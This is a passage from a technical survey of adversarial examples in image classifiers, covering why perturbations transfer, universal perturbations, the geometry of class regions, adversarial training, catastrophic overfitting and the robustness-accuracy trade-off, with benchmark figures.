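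If the perturbations only exploited accidents of the first network, the second network should learn nothing useful about real cats. On CIFAR-10, it reached 63.3% accuracy when the new labels were random, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. It still reached 43.7% in a harder version, where the new label was always the next class in the list, so that everything a person could see pointed consistently to the wrong answer.

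Other results support the idea that fragile patterns help accuracy. Yin and colleagues' networks reached over 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only fine detail that people can barely see. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the last few points of test accuracy came with a considerable increase in gradient norms, and that stopping training early made networks less vulnerable.

Replies to the experiment appeared in the same year. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. A new network trained on images perturbed this way learned almost nothing about the real classes, so only some adversarial examples carry useful features. Eric Wallace showed that networks could learn to classify from unaltered images with another network's wrong labels. A network's mistakes evidently contain information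 about what it has learned, so the experiment's result with relabelled pictures may be one case of a more general effect.

Salvatore and colleagues add that reliance on particular features would not explain why robust networks differ from ordinary ones across the whole input space. This leaves a gap in the account more than it counts against it. A larger gap is that the experiment does not show how much of a typical perturbation consists of useful features, since a small part could be enough to teach a second network.

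#### Why perturbations transfer

The features account can explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one network reverses it for the others. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training several architectures on pictures altered with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those pictures were generally fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

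In the half-space model, a perturbation crafted on one network can fool another even if their gradients are only weakly aligned. If the gradients at an image have a cosine similarity of c and both boundaries are at a distance r, a perturbation along the first network's gradient must have length r/c to reach the second network's boundary, because each unit of length moves the image only c towards it. With c = 0.1, that is ten times the smallest perturbation. Averaging the gradients of many surrogates cancels the parts specific to each network, and the required length falls towards r/√c, or about 3.2r. Attacking several surrogates at once should therefore help, as it did in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

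Their budget of 16/255 allows a perturbation of length 24 on an ImageNet photograph, while DeepFool's average perturbation for GoogLeNet was roughly 0.4 on a photograph of typical brightness. With more than sixty times the minimum length available, a cosine of about 0.02 could be enough for an attack to transfer, if the boundaries stayed flat that far out. High transfer rates at such budgets are therefore evidence of some alignment between networks, but not of close alignment.

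### One perturbation for most images

The same direction can also fool a network on different images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues constructed a single perturbation that changes a network's label on most photographs. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would take the image across the boundary, adds it to the perturbation, and projects the total back into the budget.

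With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 brightness steps, the resulting perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. Those made for VGG-19 also changed the labels of more than half of the photographs on other architectures.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" compared a universal perturbation with random noise on the CaffeNet network. The universal perturbation, with an ℓ2 length of 7.8, changed about 85% of the labels, while random perturbations of the same length changed only 10%. The paper then collected the directions from many images to their nearest decision boundaries and found the 100 dimensions that those directions shared most. A random perturbation within these dimensions changed 38% of the labels on other images. This perturbation had not been fitted to any of those images, so the boundaries near different images must face in related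 directions.

This is hard to reconcile with isolated pockets around each image, because there would be no reason for such pockets to line up. It fits the other accounts about equally well, since a linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, a tilted boundary passes close to a whole class on the same side, and a fragile pattern that predicts "cat" in one photograph should predict it in others.

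However, universal perturbations are much longer than the smallest perturbation that works on a given image. The length of 7.8 is about 4% of a typical photograph's length, roughly twenty times DeepFool's average for GoogLeNet. Shared directions can explain errors at that distance, but the effectiveness of the very smallest perturbations seems to depend mostly on the individual image.

### Class regions that fill the input space

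Salvatore and colleagues measured the whole region that a network assigns to a class, rather than just the boundary near one photograph. They define this region as every possible image for which the network gives the class a probability above 0.9. They argue that if the region extends in nearly every direction, any image will be close to it.

To sample the region, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability until it passes 0.9. They repeat this many times and measure how widely the results spread, using the participation ratio

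(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where the λⱼ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. It equals d if all the variances are equal and 1 if there is variation in only one direction.

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's class regions had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of one class. Another estimator, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave 500 or more for the network's regions and about 20 for photographs. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave similar results for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

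They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy had regions that were lower-dimensional, down to a ratio of about 250, and farther from random images. For a few classes in the most robust networks, the samples looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, although the search had started from noise.

#### Whether starting from noise inflates the dimension

The starting points may account for much of the result. Uniform noise has the same variance in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072. For an ordinary network, the search moves each noise image only a short way before the network is confident, so the final samples are nearly the same as the starting noise. Their ratio therefore has to be close to 3,072, whatever the region looks like between samples. Thin pockets near every noise image would give the same ratio as one solid region.

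Starting from photographs should produce the opposite bias. If the search again stopped after a short distance, the samples would still vary much as photographs do, and their participation ratio would be far lower. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs but reported only the distances, which were slightly shorter than those from noise. Measuring the participation ratio of those samples would be a simple way to check for this bias.

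A related problem with the comparison to people is that the set of images they would confidently call cats also extends a little way in all 3,072 directions, since a photograph of a cat still looks like a cat after faint noise is added. A collection of ordinary photographs omits nearly all of that set.

The link between dimension and robustness also comes partly from how dimension is measured. When a region is far from the starting noise, the search has to replace more of that noise to reach it, which lowers the variance in some directions. A low dimension would then partly reflect the longer distance. One of the 18 networks also casts doubt on whether high dimension causes fragility. Its robust accuracy was 43% at 8/255, yet the ratios for its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. A region can evidently extend through almost every dimension and still lie outside the perturbation budget around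 many photographs.

The paper supports the causal claim with a model in which the region is a randomly placed ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, its expected squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is about 14 times RobustBench's ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. Dimension alone therefore does not bring the region close enough to explain invisible perturbations.

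The measurements show that an ordinary network's confident regions for every class lie close to almost any image, even one of pure noise. This agrees with Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' finding that targeted attacks needed somewhat larger perturbations than untargeted ones, but that the absolute difference was smaller at higher resolutions. The measurements show how widespread these small distances are but don't explain their cause, which the other accounts address.

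### Which accounts fit together

Several of these explanations can be true of the same network. Random initial weights give it a gradient of a certain length, nearly at right angles to the image. Training adds whatever patterns help to predict the label, including faint ones, and does little to remove sensitivity in directions in which the training images hardly vary. The resulting boundary is tilted in Tanay and Griffin's sense and nearly linear over short distances, as Goodfellow and colleagues supposed. The idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets does not fit the evidence, because adversarial directions are shared and errors under noise average into another error. The claim that photographs make the problem inevitable does not fit either, because its main assumption about the data fails.

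Researchers disagree about how much of the gradient is left over from the network's random starting weights and how much reflects patterns it learned because they were useful. Training many networks of one design on the same images, from different random weights, would help to separate the two, because learned patterns should recur across networks while leftover sensitivity should vary. The average cosine similarity c between the networks' gradients at a new photograph would measure the shared part. If c is close to 1, learned features explain nearly the whole perturbation. If c is 0.01, a perturbation made only of shared patterns would need to be about ten times as long as the smallest effective one, and the random starting weights would mostly explain why the smallest one is so small.

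## Training on crafted perturbations

In adversarial training, a network learns from images that an attack has just altered to fool it. Instead of minimising the average loss on the original images, it looks for weights w that minimise each image's worst loss within the budget, averaged over the n training images:

minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ max J(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; w), where each maximum is over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

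The two-input tilting example shows the effect of the inner maximum. The score x₁ + kx₂ equals 1 at the point (1, 0) for every k, so ordinary training does little to favor k = 0 over k = 100. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 can lower the score by 0.1√(1 + k²). This makes the worst-case score 0.9 for k = 0 and about −9 for k = 100, so adversarial training pushes k towards zero.

The inner maximum has an exact solution for any linear classifier. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack subtracts ε‖w‖₂ from the score of the correct class. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) use the exact solution to replace the inner maximization in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*. A deep network has no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with PGD.

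### One training step and its cost

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run K steps of PGD on each image, from a random start within the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed, backpropagate to the weights and update them.

Step 4 can treat the perturbation as fixed, even though the best perturbation depends on the weights. At an exact maximum, a tiny change in the weights shifts the best perturbation slightly, but that shift has no first-order effect on the loss. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the weight update is approximate too.

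Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, and the weight update needs one more of each. With K steps, training takes about K + 1 times as much computation as usual, or eight times for the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Training has to recompute the perturbations for every batch because the weights keep changing. On ImageNet, three steps are common. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four robust models, including a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L, all trained with three-step PGD and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

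### Catastrophic overfitting

Using FGSM instead of PGD reduces the computation to about twice that of ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues tried this in 2017 on a wide CIFAR-10 network, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

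The network trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM-perturbed images more accurately than unaltered ones, but PGD fooled it every time. It had learned to resist one attack without becoming robust in general.

A made-up curve shows how this can happen. Let t be the fraction of the FGSM step taken so far, and suppose the true class leads its closest rival by

1 − 6t + 6t².

The lead is 1 at the original image and falls steeply from there. A first-order expansion predicts a lead of −5 after the full step, but the actual lead there is 1 again, so FGSM fails. Between about 21% and 79% of the way, the lead is negative and the label is wrong. An attack with steps a quarter as long finds the error on its first step. The overfitted network that Teymourian and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern.

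The failure can be sudden because it reinforces itself. Once the loss starts to curve this way, FGSM produces weaker examples, and training on them favors more curvature, which makes FGSM weaker still. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this "catastrophic overfitting" and reported that accuracy under PGD could fall to zero within a few passes through the data, while accuracy under FGSM kept rising.

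That paper's remedy was to start FGSM from a random point, test a few training images with PGD during training, and stop if accuracy drops. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) found that the random start helps mainly by shortening the perturbations, so the collapse returns at larger budgets. It adds a penalty when the gradients at the image and at a random nearby point disagree. In the made-up example, the slope changes from −6 at the start of the step to +6 at the end, the kind of disagreement the penalty discourages.

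One-step training works reasonably well with these precautions. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists robust accuracies of 43.21% and 43.93% for the two methods, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, which is about four times as large.

### How robust the best networks are

The next table gives accuracy under the strongest attack known for each network, usually AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 figures come from RobustBench and the ImageNet figures from Croce and colleagues' summary of the leaderboard, both as of spring 2026.

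| Network | Weights | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255** | | | | |
| WideResNet-94-16, the leader | 366 million | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-34-20, best with no extra images | 185 million | none | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | 46 million | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 36 million | none | 94.78% | 0% |
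| **ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255** | | | | |
| Swin-L, the leader | 197 million | not listed | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ConvNeXt-L, best single convolutional network | 198 million | not listed | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 26 million | not listed | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 26 million | not listed | 76.52% | 0% |

Extra training images account for much of the progress in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million weights, reached 57.14% without them, 66.10% with 100 million synthetic images, and 70.69% with 50 million from a better image generator. A network with only 11 million weights reached 58.50% when trained on the same 100 million images, slightly more than the WideResNet-70-16 reached without extra images.

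The leading CIFAR-10 network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which fitted curves for how robust accuracy grows with model size, data and computation. The curves flatten at about 90%. The researchers also showed people the images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some of the altered images no longer showed the original object. If so, the assumption that perturbations leave the true label unchanged fails for some images at a budget of 8/255, at least at 32×32 pixels.

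The leaderboard probably understates the best results on ImageNet. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, nobody updated its code between March and late August 2025. It also omits AdvXL, a training method from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang et al., 2024). Wang et al. trained a very large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a collection of over a billion web images, and reported beating the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points. Their result would be about 71% if the previous record was the 59.56% of an earlier Swin-L.

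The listed figures for individual networks, however, may be too high. One CIFAR-10 network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but examples transferred from a related network lowered this to 64.20%. Another fell from 75.28% to 73.10% when attackers used BPDA to get gradients through an operation that masked them.

### What training does to gradients and distances

Adversarial training makes the input gradient smaller and changes how it looks. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, 2024) found that the gradients of robust ImageNet models were much smaller than usual and concentrated on object edges, so they looked more like pictures.

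Researchers have trained networks with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input, but without adversarial examples, to test whether small gradients cause robustness or merely accompany it. The first-order expansion suggests the penalty should make networks more robust, because the most an attack can increase the loss with a perturbation of a given size is proportional to the gradient's dual norm.

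With the penalty, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reached 52% robust accuracy on ImageNet using 60% of the computation of three-step PGD training, which reached 56%. For the larger Swin-L, the gap on the leaderboard is wider, 53.82% against 59.56%. The penalty worked well only in networks with smooth nonlinearities. In a ReLU network, the gradient can change abruptly when a unit switches, so a small gradient at the image guarantees less about nearby points.

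A gradient that looks like a picture is not good evidence of robustness. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network's input derivatives to resemble photographs, but that network has a robust accuracy of 0.26% on the leaderboard. Later work by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, however, also improved robustness considerably by training gradients to concentrate on image edges, without penalising their size.

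Robust networks are also less confident. Salvatore and colleagues report typical confidences of 60% to 70% on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, against 95% or more for ordinary networks. If all the remaining probability went to one other class, the top score would lead that class's score by 2.9 at 95% confidence, but by only 0.6 at 65%. The distance to the boundary is roughly this lead divided by the gradient's length, so the gradient has to shrink by a factor of almost five just to keep the distance the same, and training evidently shrinks it by much more.

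Adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from the images. On the ℓ2 leaderboard, attacks with a budget of 0.5 fool the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on every image but leave the best ℓ2-trained network with 84.97% accuracy. Robustness to noise probably improves less than this distance suggests, because the adversarially trained network that Ford and colleagues tested made more errors under noise than it would have with a flat boundary at the same distance.

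### The loss of clean accuracy

Tanner and colleagues split the error rate under attack into clean error, the share of images that the network gets wrong without an attack, and boundary error, the share that it gets right but that an attack can make it misclassify. The leaderboard figures split as follows.

| Network | Clean error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5.2% | 94.8% |
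| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 12.9% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10, the leader | 6.3% | 20.0% |
| ImageNet, the leader | 21.4% | 18.9% |

Training methods can trade accuracy on unaltered images against robustness to attack. TRADES, a widely used method from 2019, minimises the loss on unaltered images plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs before and after the attack. Increasing the penalty's weight favours robustness. On the WideResNet-34-10 design that Mądry and colleagues used, TRADES scores 2.2 points lower than their method on unaltered images and 9 points higher on attacked ones.

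Whether some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable depends on the data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) proved that a loss is unavoidable in a constructed problem. The label is +1 or −1, and one input matches it 95% of the time. Another 10,000 inputs are noisy, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of only 0.03 times the label. Averaging the noisy inputs gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every input by 0.06 can reverse the means of the noisy inputs, so that their average is right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first input is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, so any accuracy above 95% has to come from the inputs whose means the attacker can reverse.

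Tanner and colleagues studied linear classifiers of data with several groups of features, which differ in how much they vary, how much they matter for the label and how easily an attacker can change them. In their model, by contrast, defending some directions reduced clean accuracy, but defending others did not. Photographs presumably contain features of both kinds, but neither model shows in what proportion.

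The CIFAR-10 results suggest that much of the loss comes from a lack of data. Adding 50 million synthetic images to the WideResNet-70-16's training data raised its robust accuracy by 13.6 points and its clean accuracy from 85.29% to 93.25%, whereas a strict trade-off between the two would have lowered one of them.

Combining networks recovers more of the lost clean accuracy. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one without further training. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, its clean accuracy is 83.08%, compared with 75.22% for the leading single network, and its robust accuracy is 41.80%, compared with 42.66%.

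Adversarial training still considerably reduces accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs. It lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 12.5 points. The fair baseline for the robust ConvNeXt-L is an ordinary ConvNeXt-L, which reaches about 84%, and the robust model scores six points lower. It still outperforms an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Perturbations outside the training budget

Adversarial training only covers perturbations that the attack used in training can produce. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change 16 values by 32 brightness steps each, but a network trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 was only trained on changes of up to 8 steps per value. The robust MNIST network had the same weakness when Gaussian noise moved pixels beyond its ℓ∞ budget.

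A network's design affects how well robustness to one type of attack carries over to others. ConvNeXt and many vision transformers begin by cutting the image into separate patches. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced this stage with a few ordinary convolutional layers and found that ℓ∞ training then gave more protection against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

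Adversarially trained networks can also do worse than ordinary ones on changes that no attacker made. On the heaviest fog in a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for the ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three ℓ∞-trained ones. Fog changes an image's broad areas of light and dark, which correspond to low frequencies, and Yin and colleagues had found that adversarial training makes networks more sensitive to the lowest frequencies.

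Across all types of corruption, the results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network averages 73.46% accuracy, while an ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-34-10 averages 76.78% despite being nearly ten points less accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, an ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-50-2 averages 36.09%, slightly below the 39.48% of an ordinary ResNet-50.
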